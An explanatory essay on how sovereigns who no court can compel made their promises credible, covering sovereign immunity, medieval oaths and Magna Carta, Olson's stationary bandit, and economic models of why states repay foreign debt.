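# How rulers above the law were made to keep their commitments

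## Why is a promise by a ruler above the law hard to believe?

A king who borrows money promises to repay it, but he controls the army and the courts, so nobody can force him to repay when the debt is due. Lenders know this in advance, so they refuse to lend, or they lend little and charge high interest to cover the risk. Being above the law therefore makes it harder for the king to borrow, even when he sincerely intends to repay.

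Almost anyone who deals with a ruler on trust runs the same risk. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a study of how the English state raised money, mentions officers who serve before receiving their salary and pension, and contractors who deliver goods before being paid. Europeans in the seventeenth century could read about this risk in Machiavelli, who had advised rulers to break their word when keeping it would hurt them, and in the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had reported that nearly all jurists thought human law could not enforce a king's contracts with his subjects.

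In political economy, a sovereign is a ruler or government that no higher authority can compel. People who deal with a sovereign lack an enforcer, meaning a third party able and willing to punish a broken promise, such as a court backed by police. Under the legal doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody may sue a government without its consent. Lehman and Phelps's *Sovereign Immunity* traces the doctrine to the old English principle that the monarch can do no wrong. Courts long gave foreign states the same protection, until Belgium and Italy led the way in hearing claims over states' commercial dealings. *A Primer on Foreign Sovereign Immunity*, from Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that this was partly because the bar seemed unfair to private creditors. When Monaco tried to sue Mississippi over state bonds it had received as a gift, the US Supreme Court held that it could not hear the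 case without Mississippi's consent (decision reproduced by Justia).

Ordinary borrowers benefit when someone can force them to keep their promises. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. He explained that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A firm that its creditors can sue is able to borrow, sign contracts and do business with people it might harm. A king whom nobody can sue lacks this power.

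The problem arises even if the king is honest. Before the loan, promising to repay is his best policy because it brings in the money. Once he has the money, repayment only costs him. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is not the one the announcer will later prefer to carry out. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but both men know that once free he would have every reason to talk. To be believed, the prisoner may have to confess to some crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. The king likewise needs to make himself punishable if he breaks his promise. Money and Banking's *Time consistency*, a primer on the same idea in economic policy, concludes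 that policymakers with less discretion can get better results.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because they can see that the promiser will want to keep it, or be unable to break it, when the time comes. The economic historian North makes this distinction in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, following the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. If the promiser will still want to keep the commitment, Shepsle calls its credibility motivational. Such a commitment is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside enforcer. If the promiser cannot act otherwise, the credibility is imperative, as when Ulysses's crew tied him to the mast before the Sirens began to sing.

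A buyer may also believe a ruler's promise only in part, and the less he believes it, the less he will pay for it. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* gives a formula for this. Let P be the probability that the government will be unable to rewrite a promise on its own when payment falls due. A risk-neutral buyer will pay up to P times what he expects from a constrained government, plus (1 − P) times what he expects from an unconstrained one. Suppose he expects a royal note to bring 110 if the government is constrained and 40 if it is not. At P = 0.5 he will pay at most 75, so the king gets 35 less for the note than he could if buyers were sure he would be constrained.

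### When does repayment pay?

Suppose that a king owes 110, due today. Access to credit is worth 10 to him in every later period, and lenders will never deal with him again if he defaults, that is, fails to pay on the agreed terms. How much the later gains count depends on his discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight he puts on next period's gains relative to today's. A patient king has a high δ. Ten in the next period is worth 10δ to him now, ten in the period after that is worth 10δ², and the whole endless series adds up to 10δ/(1 − δ). So he repays if

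10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 110.

When the ruler's discount factor, δ, is 0.95, the future is worth 190 to him and he repays. If a war for survival lowers δ to 0.85, the future is worth about 57 and he defaults. The threshold is δ = 11/12, or about 0.917, so a small drop in δ can turn a reliable borrower into a defaulter.

A ruler's δ falls when he thinks he is more likely to lose his throne, even if he is as patient as before. If a king weighs the next period at 0.95 and then comes to think he has a one in ten chance of losing his throne before it arrives, he will weigh it at about 0.855. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give this as their main reason for doubting that the wish to borrow again can make a ruler keep his promises. Early modern states were often at war, wars grew more expensive, and a ruler who might not survive had little reason to protect his future credit.

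The danger has to last for the king to discount the future enough to default. If he expects δ to return to 0.95 after one bad period, the future is still worth 170 to him and he pays. With these numbers, the war must last six periods to bring that value below 110. But war also makes money in hand more useful. If each coin is worth 1.75 times as much to him as in peacetime, keeping the 110 is worth 192, and he defaults even at δ = 0.95. *Confiscation by the Ruler* (Barzel 1992) includes this second effect in its account of medieval lending, where a jump in the ruler's demand for funds is enough to make seizure profitable.

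Lenders can make the same calculation, but it depends on the king's δ on the day the debt falls due, which nobody knows when the loan is signed. A lender who fears a long war will keep the debt below 57, although the king could credibly owe 190 if peace were certain. His credit therefore shrinks when he needs it most. The example also favors the king by assuming that every lender will shun a defaulter for good, which formal models of sovereign debt give reason to doubt.

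### A good record, or rules that leave no leeway

North and Weingast describe two ways a ruler can make his promises believable. He can behave responsibly for long enough that people expect him to keep following his own rules, or he can accept rules that leave him no leeway to break his promises. They had "very seldom observed" the first way succeed on its own, because the strain of paying for government sooner or later pushed rulers into breaking agreements.

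The evidence comes from the Stuarts, who took the English throne in 1603. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. It borrowed just under £100,000 in 1617 and did not repay it until 1628. People called these forced loans because the Crown obtained most of them under threat. In 1626 it imprisoned leading refusers or conscripted them for service abroad. On the simple argument from reputation, the Stuarts should have repaid on time because they wanted to borrow again, but they repaid late.

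A ruler can also break a promise by reducing the value of what he has sold. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. By 1614 the sales had brought in £90,000. He then lowered the price and sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220. Earlier buyers kept their titles but lost the scarcity they had paid for. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* calls this "erosion" and argues that a promise is only as strong as the weakest of the legal limits on the ruler.

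"Very seldom" needs qualifying. North and Weingast cite the historian John Veitch, who found that medieval states generally kept up a reputation for honouring debts, and that the great repudiations came when a second, richer source of funds appeared. In the worked example, a new lender reduces the value of the old lender's future credit below 10. Rulers seldom managed an unbroken record, and a lender can learn little from a run of good years about whether he will be repaid in a bad one.

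It is hard to see how even rules that leave no leeway can bind a ruler whom nobody can compel. North and Weingast answer that a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reason to abide by the bargain after they have made it. Their chief case is England after 1688, where the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans. Rules and reputation are therefore more alike than they first appear, since rules also depend on people's incentives. Even Ulysses depended on sailors who preferred to leave him tied. North and Weingast accordingly treat institutions as a complement to reputation, most useful in the years when reputation alone would fail.

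### The stationary bandit

If rulers are so free to take, why do they not take everything? The best-known answer comes from the economist Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He began with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and for defeating White Wolf's large roving band. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits, although he robbed them continuously while the bandits soon moved on.

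Olson explains a ruler's restraint by how much he loses when people stop producing. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, and his victims learn not to make anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out profits more from taking a regular, moderate share than from plunder, because people who can keep the rest will plant and build, and his share will grow. Olson calls this stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest.

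How far a ruler restrains himself depends on the size of his share. Suppose he collects a third of any rise in national income. He will spend on roads or public order until the last coin he spends raises national income by three coins, because he gets one of the three back. He will raise taxes until one more coin of revenue would shrink national income by three coins, because he would lose his one-coin share of those three. He takes less than a plunderer would, but he still charges whatever rate brings in the most revenue. Olson names the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain among those who collected all they could. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), a formal version of the argument, proves that a ruling majority which also earns its living in the market will always take less for itself than an autocrat does.

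Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson himself thought that the social costs of autocrats came mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. But satisfying those appetites takes revenue, so the ruler still has a stake in output. The objection is stronger for a ruler who wants something that his subjects' prosperity does not help him get, and the theory explains little about how such a ruler behaves.

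Even for the rulers it does describe, the encompassing interest explains why they take moderately, not why they would keep a particular promise. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 6 a year in tax, a ruler with a discount factor δ of 0.95 values the future tax at 114 and leaves the mill alone. At δ = 0.85 he values it at 34 and seizes the mill. A lower δ thus weakens his restraint as well as his willingness to repay. Olson agreed that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset whose tax over that year is less than its value, and that one with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again. He therefore thought subjects had good reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life. Since an autocrat can overrule any judge and may at any time come to take a short view, Olson concluded that his promises are "never completely credible".

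Even a patient ruler's interests would not fully match a lender's. The ruler has a stake in the whole harvest, which hardly changes if one lender goes unpaid. Other lenders may become afraid to lend, but then the ruler is restrained by the loss of their loans, which is the earlier argument about future credit.

Barzel describes how English kings' financial stake in Jewish lenders' loans protected those loans for a time. The medieval Church forbade Christians to charge one another interest, so the kings let Jewish lenders serve their Christian subjects and taxed the lenders heavily. By one estimate, the tax raised £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, about a seventh of royal revenue. A king who seized the loans would have lost that income, because he could not charge interest himself. Barzel argues that a high enough tax therefore made the promise not to confiscate self-enforcing. But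 on his account, the king's incentive would change if he needed more money or if rival lenders arrived. Henry III, who reigned from 1216 to 1272, imposed a series of confiscatory taxes on the Jewish community, and Edward I expelled its impoverished remaining members in 1290.

### What can stand in for an enforcer

In the wartime example the value of future credit falls about 53 short of the debt. Something must either make up the 53 or take the decision out of the king's hands. The main candidates are these:

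- Conscience, if the ruler fears God or dishonour enough for a broken word to cost him something even when nobody can punish him.
- Loss of future dealings, when lenders, traders or allies refuse to have anything more to do with him.
- Collective resistance, when enough subjects act together to threaten his revenue or his throne.
- Another body's consent, when the ruler cannot change the terms unless, say, a parliament agrees.
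- Delegation, when he hands the decision to someone who does not share his temptation, such as an independent central bank.

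## Did oaths, divine law and natural law bind kings?

In the wartime example, the king's future credit fell 53 short of his debt. If he believes that God punishes oath-breakers, guilt or fear might make up the difference. Conscience also has an advantage over the wish to borrow again during a dangerous war, because the war makes future loans worth less to him but brings nearer any judgment he expects from God when he dies.

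The trouble is that lenders cannot see how much he fears God. Suppose that any king would repay 57 in wartime out of self-interest, and that only a devout one would repay the full 110. A lender who puts the probability that the king is devout at q expects 110q from the larger promise, and this exceeds 57 only if q is above about 0.52. At lower odds an oath adds nothing to what the king can borrow, even if he is in fact devout. (A similar doubt hangs over the values that developers train into AI systems.)

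A devout king may also persuade himself that he is not committing a breach, or find someone with the authority to excuse him. The writers who held that kings were bound allowed for both.

### Under God and under the law

At their coronation, English kings of the thirteenth century swore to keep the peace for the Church and all Christian people, to forbid robbery by subjects of every rank, and to have judgments given with equity and mercy, so that God might show them mercy in turn. The king's own hope of mercy thus depended on how he ruled. This version of the oath, which the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Property* gives in translation, comes from a legal treatise named after the judge Henry de Bracton, who was probably not its only author. The Ames Foundation dates an edited text to the late 1230s and thinks that Bracton was the last owner of the manuscript and made the later additions.

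According to the treatise, the king must be "not under man but under God and under the law". But if he breaks the law, no writ (the order that began a lawsuit) can be issued against him. His subject can only petition him to correct the wrong, and if he refuses, the treatise considers it punishment enough that he must await God's vengeance. Yet the same treatise holds that laws are pointless without someone to enforce them, and that judgments are illusory if the judge cannot carry them out, so by its own standard the law constrains the king only as far as he fears God.

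One of the additions gives a different answer about who should enforce the law against the king. It lists his superiors as God, the law that made him king, and his court of earls and barons, armed landowners who ought to bridle him if he is lawless. It argues from the Latin word for earls, *comites*, which also means companions, that the earls are the king's partners and that a man with a partner has a master. A passage on wrongful seizure of land makes the same suggestion more tentatively, saying that the king need only await God's vengeance unless one holds that the baronage may and should correct him in his own court.

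The theologian Thomas Aquinas, writing later in the same century, held that a law directs people by telling them what to do and coerces those who will not do it. In New Advent's *Question 96. The power of human law*, he argues that the law cannot coerce a sovereign, since no man coerces himself and nobody is competent to pass sentence on a king. The law still directs the sovereign, and God will judge him by it, but he must follow it of his own free will. He may also change the law, or dispense with it, when that is expedient.

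This works well only for a good king. Aquinas also taught that good people follow the law willingly and that only the wicked need coercing. A wicked king therefore needs coercing, but nobody may coerce him.

### Who can release the king?

The French jurist Jean Bodin held that a sovereign is above his own statutes but bound by his just contracts. In the *Six Books of the Commonwealth*, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* dates to 1576, he argued that nobody can bind himself in a matter that depends on his own will. A contract has another party, though, and neither side can drop it without the other's consent. God and natural law, meaning moral rules that people can discover by reason, without a ruler enacting them, bind a prince to his just contracts as they bind a private man. A royal loan is a contract, so on this doctrine the king must repay it.

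Bodin then allowed exceptions that undid much of this. He let a prince escape a promise, as a private man could, if it was unreasonable or had been obtained by fraud or threats. The encyclopedia article *Sovereignty, Theory of* adds that he made the sovereign the only judge of natural law, and let him declare a contract lapsed once he thought the subject no longer benefited from it. A king in debt could therefore decide whether he still owed the money. Bodin also doubted that oaths would help much. He wrote that a prince's word should be sacred without an oath, and that it loses its force when people think they can trust him only under oath.

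Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man bound only to himself is not bound. A sovereign who can repeal a law whenever it troubles him is therefore already free of it, since "he is free, that can be free when he will" (reproduced in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Common-Wealth*).

This is a strong argument about statutes, but it does not apply to Bodin's contracts, where the other party holds the power of release. To deal with those, Hobbes also had to claim that each subject is the author of everything the sovereign does, so that nothing the sovereign does to a subject can be an injustice, and that the sovereign decides what natural law requires. Hobbes still held that the sovereign was "the Subject of God" and bound to obey the laws of nature, but he left no person on earth who could hold the sovereign to them.

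An oath seems to bind a king more firmly than a statute, because he cannot release himself from a promise to God. But popes in medieval Europe claimed the power to release kings from their oaths, and also to punish them. The papacy did both to King John of England, who reigned from 1199 to 1216.

### The pope as enforcer

John refused to accept Stephen Langton, Pope Innocent III's choice as archbishop of Canterbury. In 1208 Innocent put England under an interdict, a ban on most church services, and in 1209 he excommunicated John, cutting him off from the Church. For more than six years, according to the British Library (2015), there were no masses or Christian burials, and the clergy could only baptise infants and hear the confessions of the dying. John gave way in May 1213. According to a later letter from Innocent, John paid compensation, restored what he had seized, and gave England and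 Ireland to the papacy, taking them back as a fief for 1,000 marks a year.

John's submission is the success story for spiritual sanctions, but it is unclear how much they contributed to it. He held out for about five years and submitted when Philip II of France was preparing to invade. His soul had been under threat since 1209, but the threat of invasion was new. His barons had not deserted him over the quarrel either. In the same letter Innocent complained that they had stood by John while he offended the Church and rebelled only after he had made amends.

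In 1215 Innocent used the same punishments against the rebels, and they failed. He ordered their excommunication on 7 July, and on 5 September his commissioners published the sentence at Dover and put London under interdict. Royal letters of the same day describe England as at war again, and the rebels went on to seize Rochester. The clergy may have been part of the reason, as Vincent (2015) shows in *Ten Letters on Anglo-Papal Diplomacy, July-September 1215*. Innocent had to threaten the English bishops with suspension if they did not publish his sentence, and the commissioners suspended Langton, who had stalled. A pope in Italy needed people in England to pronounce his punishments and act on them, so he could enforce them only where those people were willing.

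### The oath at Runnymede

Between the order and its publication the pope's letters had crossed with news of a settlement. At Runnymede in June 1215 John had granted the rebels Magna Carta, a list of limits on what he could do to his subjects. By its closing words, in the translation by the Magna Carta Project, both sides swore to observe it "in good faith and without evil intent". The barons did not leave it there. Clause 61, which stands in full in the Magna Carta Project's *Suffix A*, set up the following procedure:

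- The barons choose twenty-five of their number to watch over the charter.
- If the king or his officers break it, four of the twenty-five show him the offence and demand redress.
- If he has not put it right within forty days, the twenty-five, deciding by majority, may seize his castles, lands and possessions with the help of "the commune of the whole land". They must spare the king, the queen and their children.
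- Once they have their redress, they obey him as before.

Under clause 61, anyone who wished could swear to obey the twenty-five and join them in attacking John, and John undertook to order the unwilling to swear as well. The barons had sworn fealty to him and would break that oath by rebelling, so the clause gave them his permission in advance.

The drafters also expected John to ask the pope for a release. Vincent points out that an earlier draft would have required the archbishop, the bishops and the papal envoy Pandulf to give bonds that John would never seek one. The charter itself contained only John's own promise that he would not seek a release and that any he obtained would be void.

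On 24 August, ten weeks after the date on the charter, Innocent annulled it. He reasoned that John had agreed under "violence and fear", that the barons had made themselves judges in their own cause, and that England was a papal fief whose rights John could not give away. Besides releasing John from his oath, Innocent forbade him to keep the charter, under threat of excommunication, which gave a God-fearing king a religious reason to break his word.

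The charter had apparently failed before news of the release reached England. Letters from Italy took four or five weeks, so Vincent reckons that the annulment arrived shortly after 20 September. By then king, Church and barons had all repudiated the settlement, and John had gone back to war without waiting for the release.

Later kings asked for the same favour. *Papal Releases from Royal Oaths* (1971) discusses papal letters of 1261, which freed Henry III from reforms that his barons had imposed in 1258, and of 1305, which freed Edward I from his confirmation of the charters. It describes kings and popes as combining against magnates who had grown too strong. The article also cites a rule of Church law that an oath follows the nature of the act to which it is attached, so if an agreement is void, for example because it was extorted, the oath is void too. This rule is a problem for anyone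 bargaining with a sovereign, since subjects usually win large concessions from a king when he has little choice but to agree.

### The charge against Richard II

In 1399 Henry, duke of Lancaster, took the throne from his cousin Richard II. The official account of the deposition, the "Record and Process", sets out the coronation oath and then thirty-three articles against Richard, several of which charge him with perjury. Richard was already Henry's prisoner, and the oath had not brought about his capture, even though he should be the clearest example of an English king punished for breaking his oath.

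According to the 1587 text of Raphael Holinshed's chronicle, Henry's side drew up the articles against Richard so that the commons "might be persuaded" that he deserved to lose his crown. Holinshed adds that parliament postponed reading the articles for more pressing business, and the lords went from Richard's resignation to naming the men who would pronounce sentence. Historians distrust the official account, which a 2019 summary of H. G. Richardson's 1937 article *Richard II's Last Parliament* calls propagandistic. Richardson relied on the roll of Henry's coronation, which he thought was the earlier document. It records that Richard's resignation was announced and accepted in parliament.

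Propaganda is poor evidence of what Richard did and no evidence of what he feared, but it is better evidence about its audience. Henry's supporters would hardly have accused Richard of perjury unless they thought the people they had to win over would care about it.

### Belief, or a public standard?

Kings may have been restrained by their own belief that they were bound. Or an oath may have mattered because other people heard it, so they all knew what counted as a breach and had a respectable reason to resist. (A later section explains how such a shared standard helps subjects act together.) These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that kings will swear solemnly and usually avoid open perjury.

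A king's conduct near death can help show whether he kept his word out of fear of God or of other people. Future loans and loyal subjects are worth almost nothing to a dying king, and God's judgment is close. A king who feared only other people should therefore become careless about his commitments, while a believer should become scrupulous. In his will, made in October 1216 as he was dying, John asked his executors to make amends to God and the Church for the wrongs he had done them, but he made no such request for the barons. This suggests that he feared God's judgment, though he may also have wanted to secure the Church's protection for his nine-year-old heir.

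Promises that nobody else knew of would be another good test, since only belief could make a king keep them, but they are also the least likely to have left a record.

The papal releases are more useful evidence. A king who wanted only to ease his conscience could have asked for a private absolution, and he would have waited for it before breaking his oath. Innocent addressed the annulment of 1215 to all the faithful and wrote separately to tell the barons to give up the charter, but he was too late to affect what John did. This release therefore looks designed to take away the barons' justification, though it does not show that John believed nothing. The older church history on CCEL says he swore at Runnymede with no intention of keeping his oath, but that is an inference from what he did afterwards. His piety is just as hard to judge. He took a crusader's vow in 1215, which gave him legal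 protection against his enemies, and *Papal Releases from Royal Oaths* notes that some contemporaries doubted his motives.

The public reading also explains why some royal promises outlived the men who made them. Henry I issued a charter of promises when his reign began, more than a century before Runnymede, and Ames Foundation's *English Legal History* (2026) reports little controversy that it was one of the sources of Magna Carta. Any obligation Henry felt ended with his death in 1135, but John's opponents could still use his text. Magna Carta also outlived the king who granted it. Adam Smith Institute's *Magna Carta* observes that the clause for restraining the king soon disappeared, while from 1225 kings granted many such charters voluntarily. A voluntary grant was harder to attack as the product of force.

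A standard can bind a king only if others are independent enough to invoke it against him. Parliament of Australia's *The Other 1215* follows the historian Brian Tierney in tracing the rule of law to the division of medieval power among popes, emperors, bishops and lords, each of whom claimed an authority the others had not given them. King John's reign fits this account only in part, because the division that let his barons appeal to the Church also gave him the support of the pope.

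On balance, the public reading explains the English cases better. Fear of God may well have made kings slower to break their word, but we cannot show from any of these cases that it stopped a king who had a pressing reason to break it and a fair chance of getting away with it.

When Parliament rewrote the coronation oath for William III and Mary II, it clarified what the monarch was promising. In the *Coronation Oath Act 1688*, it complained that earlier oaths used "doubtfull Words and Expressions" about ancient laws that nobody knew any longer, which made it hard to show that a king had broken his oath. Under the new form, monarchs swear to govern by the kingdom's laws and customs and "according to the Statutes in Parlyament Agreed on", which anyone can look up. They still lay a hand on the Gospels and ask for God's help, and the Act provides no penalty for a monarch who breaks the oath.

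## Why repay a debt that no court can collect?

For most of the past two centuries, courts could do little more for a state's foreign lenders than for subjects who relied on a royal oath. States still mostly paid their debts. Since 1820, a government that borrows abroad has had less than a one in fifty chance of defaulting in any given year. Economists have argued for more than forty years about why states repay.

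### Borrowing for bad years

Developing countries' long-term debt to private lenders grew from $32 billion in 1972 to $161 billion in 1978, as banks lent to them heavily. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) gave what became the standard explanation for why governments repay such debts. They argued that a government whose income rises and falls repays so that it can keep borrowing in bad years. If it can borrow after a failed harvest and repay after a good one, its people escape the worst of the shortfall. A government that defaults loses this protection because lenders refuse it any more loans.

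Suppose that a state's income alternates between 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the next good year, so it spends 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. This helps because an extra coin matters more when the state is poor. Let G be the well-being it gains from the loan in a bad year, and C the well-being it gives up by repaying in a good year. A state that repays bears C now, gains G next year, bears C again the year after, and so on. With a discount factor of δ, the whole series adds up to (δG − C)/(1 − δ²), so the state repays if

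δG ≥ C.

Economists often measure well-being by the logarithm of spending, which makes a doubling worth the same to rich and poor. On that measure G is about 0.223 and C about 0.192. The state repays at δ = 0.95, where δG is 0.212 and exceeds C, but defaults at δ = 0.85, where δG falls to 0.190.

As the loan grows, each extra coin relieves less hardship in the bad year and is harder to give up in the good one. At δ = 0.95, the two sides of the condition are equal at a loan of about 29, which is the state's debt ceiling. A lender who knows this will not lend more at any interest rate because, as Eaton and Gersovitz point out, a higher rate does not deter a government that does not intend to pay it.

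The most a state can borrow depends on how much its income varies, because exclusion from future loans hurts more when income swings widely. A state whose income alternates between 130 and 70 can borrow about 49, while one whose income alternates between 110 and 90 can borrow only about 10. A country whose income keeps growing would like to borrow now and repay when it is rich, but by then it may not expect to need another loan, so it has less reason to repay this one.

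Actual incomes are less regular, and a debt may fall due in the middle of a run of bad years, when paying hurts most. Eaton and Gersovitz therefore expected defaults to come in hard times. The political scientist Michael Tomz and the economist Mark Wright tested this in 2007 using data on 175 borrowers since 1820. They found output below its trend in only about 60 percent of defaults, and on average by just 1.6 percent. Researchers using other methods have found deeper slumps.

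### Default, then save

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) challenged the central premise of this theory in *Sovereign Debt*. A ban on new loans can deter only a state that expects to need them, and they argued that a state that defaults at the right moment will never need to borrow again.

In the example, the debt peaks at 21 in each good year. Suppose the state keeps the 21 and deposits it in a foreign bank at 5 percent, the rate it was paying. In the bad year it withdraws 22.05. In the next good year it deposits another 21, which it would otherwise have owed to its lenders.

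| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 80 |
| Spending if the state repays and borrows again | 120 − 21 = 99 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Spending if it defaults and saves | 120 − 21 = 99 | 80 + 22.05 = 102.05 |

The defaulter spends as much as before in good years and 2.05 more in every bad year, for ever.

The same trick works for any pattern of loans and repayments in which the debt reaches a peak, D. The state defaults on the day it owes D. From then on it pays into an account whatever it would have paid its lenders, and draws out whatever they would have lent. The balance on any date equals D minus what the state would have owed on that date. Since the debt would never have exceeded D, the balance never falls below zero. Each year the state can also spend the interest on D.

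When bad years come at random, savings might run out, so the state buys insurance and pays for it in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each year is good or bad. If the state pays 20 today, an insurer can afford to pay it 42 next year if that year is bad and nothing if it is good, because an even chance of 42 is worth 21, or 20 plus interest. The state buys this contract every year, paying the first premium with the money it owed its lenders. It then spends 100 in good years (120 − 20) and 102 in bad ones (80 + 42 − 20).

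Lenders can work this out beforehand, so they will not let the debt reach D, where the state would default. But then some smaller sum becomes the peak, and the state would default there instead. The same argument applies to every sum above zero, so a reputation for repayment supports no lending. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that loans to small countries must rest on direct sanctions, meaning penalties that go beyond a refusal to lend.

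Their conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The debt has a peak, because no lender will let a state owe more than its future income is worth.
- A defaulter can still save, or buy prepaid insurance, at the market rate.
- Whoever holds the defaulter's money pays it out as agreed.
- The old creditors cannot seize that money.
- Nobody punishes the default in any other way.

Eaton and Gersovitz had already doubted that a defaulter's savings would be safe. In late 1979 banks had frozen Iranian balances held abroad and used them to offset what Iran owed them. A defaulter might therefore have to keep gold at home, where it earns nothing. In the worked example gold is still enough, because 21 in the vault is still 21 a year later and the loan brought in only 20. Gold works badly only when bad years can come in a row. Two would empty the vault, whereas a patient lender might have let the state postpone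 its payment.

### Who will hold a defaulter's money?

The deposit in Bulow and Rogoff's argument is itself a promise. The state hands over 21 and trusts a foreign bank to return 22.05. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, objected that this assumes an enforcer for the bank's promises but none for the state's. They built a model in which nobody can force anybody to pay, and showed that lending survives because anyone may cheat a cheater. It works as follows:

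1. The state misses a payment. Its old lender refuses further loans until the state makes a payment large enough to give him the whole gain from starting again.
2. A new bank considers lending the state 20 in the meantime. When the 21 falls due, the old lender can offer to resume business for less, say 15. The state would accept and leave the new bank unpaid.
3. The new bank foresees this and does not lend.
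4. If the state tries to deposit money with the new bank instead, the bank keeps it. Nobody punishes the bank, because its customer was already a cheat.

Kletzer and Wright's ban also fixes a weakness in Eaton and Gersovitz's threat of permanent exclusion. A lender who shuts a state out for good loses a customer. The state knows that both sides would gain by resuming business, so it has reason to doubt the threat. In Kletzer and Wright's model, the ban can be as short as one period. The lender profits from insisting on it because he collects the gain when business resumes, and the state can't offer him a better deal.

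This answers Bulow and Rogoff only if the parties are patient and every bank can see who has cheated whom. Kletzer and Wright also assume that income cannot be stored, as when a harvest rots. A state with a secure vault could still default and save in the regular cycle above, because it does not need a bank. The model fits best where income is irregular and courts are weak. Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, apply it to Philip II of Spain and his Genoese bankers. Philip's foreign bankers could and did keep money that he had deposited with them.

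Today, a bank in London or New York that refused to pay a state what it owed would expect to lose in court, which makes Bulow and Rogoff's assumption of a trustworthy bank more realistic. But a court that can make the bank pay the state may also be able to make the bank pay the state's creditors.

### Are defaulters shut out?

If outsiders respect the ban, nobody should lend to a state in default. This was nearly true in the nineteenth century. Tomz found that, of sixteen governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed while still in default. Greece, which defaulted in 1826, had to wait until 1833 and needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia.

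Modern defaulters do much better. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) traced 54,881 bank loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies took from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. It counted a defaulter as back in the market once its debt to any one creditor rose. By that measure, the median defaulter was shut out for nine months, and 61 percent had borrowed again within a year. More than three quarters borrowed again before settling with their old creditors.

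Earlier researchers had found that countries were shut out of credit markets for several years after a default, partly because they looked at total debt, which falls if a country repays old lenders faster than it borrows from new ones. Ecuador's total debt to private foreign creditors fell for six years running after its 1999 default. Yet in 2003 and 2004 the country took syndicated loans of close to $100 million, led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA.

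Banks might have made some of these loans defensively, so that a debtor could go on paying them. Graf von Luckner and Horn therefore did a second count, limited to loans from creditors to whom the country owed nothing at the time. Within a year of default, 45 percent of countries had found such a lender. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Kletzer and Wright, in which new lenders stay away until the state has settled with the creditors it defaulted on.

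Countries that defaulted still lost much of their access to credit. New lending to them fell by 53 percent on average, and by about 90 percent in the fourth year, and took more than a decade to recover. More than half of a country's private foreign creditors never lent to it again. The estimates compare each country with itself before and after default, and with other countries in the same year. Some of the fall may reflect the economic crisis that often came with a default, since this method cannot fully separate the two.

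Eaton and Gersovitz were therefore right that a state that defaults loses much of its credit, but the punishment is milder than in their theory. Graf von Luckner and Horn calculate that, in the standard models, exclusions as short as those they found could not support the debts that countries actually carry.

Lenders also charge defaulters more. Tomz compared thirty governments in 1872 and found that past defaulters and first-time borrowers paid over 8 percent, while those with good records paid around 5.5. He argues that investors do not know which governments are reliable, so they judge them by their records and make allowance for circumstances. Later evidence supports the claim that investors allow for circumstances. Half of defaulters had still not regained normal access to credit seven years after the default ended, by a strict test that requires a sizeable net inflow of money. Among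 defaulters that had suffered a natural disaster, half regained access within three years.

Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch estimate that, in recent decades, default raised a government's borrowing costs by three to four percentage points on average, and by more than five when it imposed large losses on lenders. These higher rates look more like compensation for risk than punishment. Peter Lindert and Peter Morton found that lenders earned nothing extra on foreign government debt from 1850 to 1983 after accounting for losses.

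### Trade, gunboats and bondholders at home

Bulow and Rogoff's argument does not apply to a penalty that savings cannot offset. They proposed one in a companion article, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, in which creditors might disrupt a defaulter's trade. The article treats the assets that most poor countries hold abroad as trivial beside their debts. Suppose the disruption would cost the state 10 a year. The state would pay up to 10 a year to avoid it, and if the two sides split the difference, it pays 5. At 5 percent interest, 5 a year for ever is worth 100, so the state can credibly owe 100, whatever the contract says. Kletzer and Wright compare these payments to protection money.

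Trade falls after defaults. *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts* (Rose, 2005) compared actual trade between countries with the amount predicted from their size, distance and other features. After a debtor renegotiated what it owed to other governments, its trade with those creditors ran about 8 percent a year below the prediction for some fifteen years. If creditors were deliberately punishing the debtor, its trade with them should fall more than its trade with everyone else. José Martínez and Guido Sandleris found that it fell less, so the decline is probably not a punishment. Banks may have withdrawn the short-term credit that exporters rely on, though that credit recovers too quickly to explain the whole decline.

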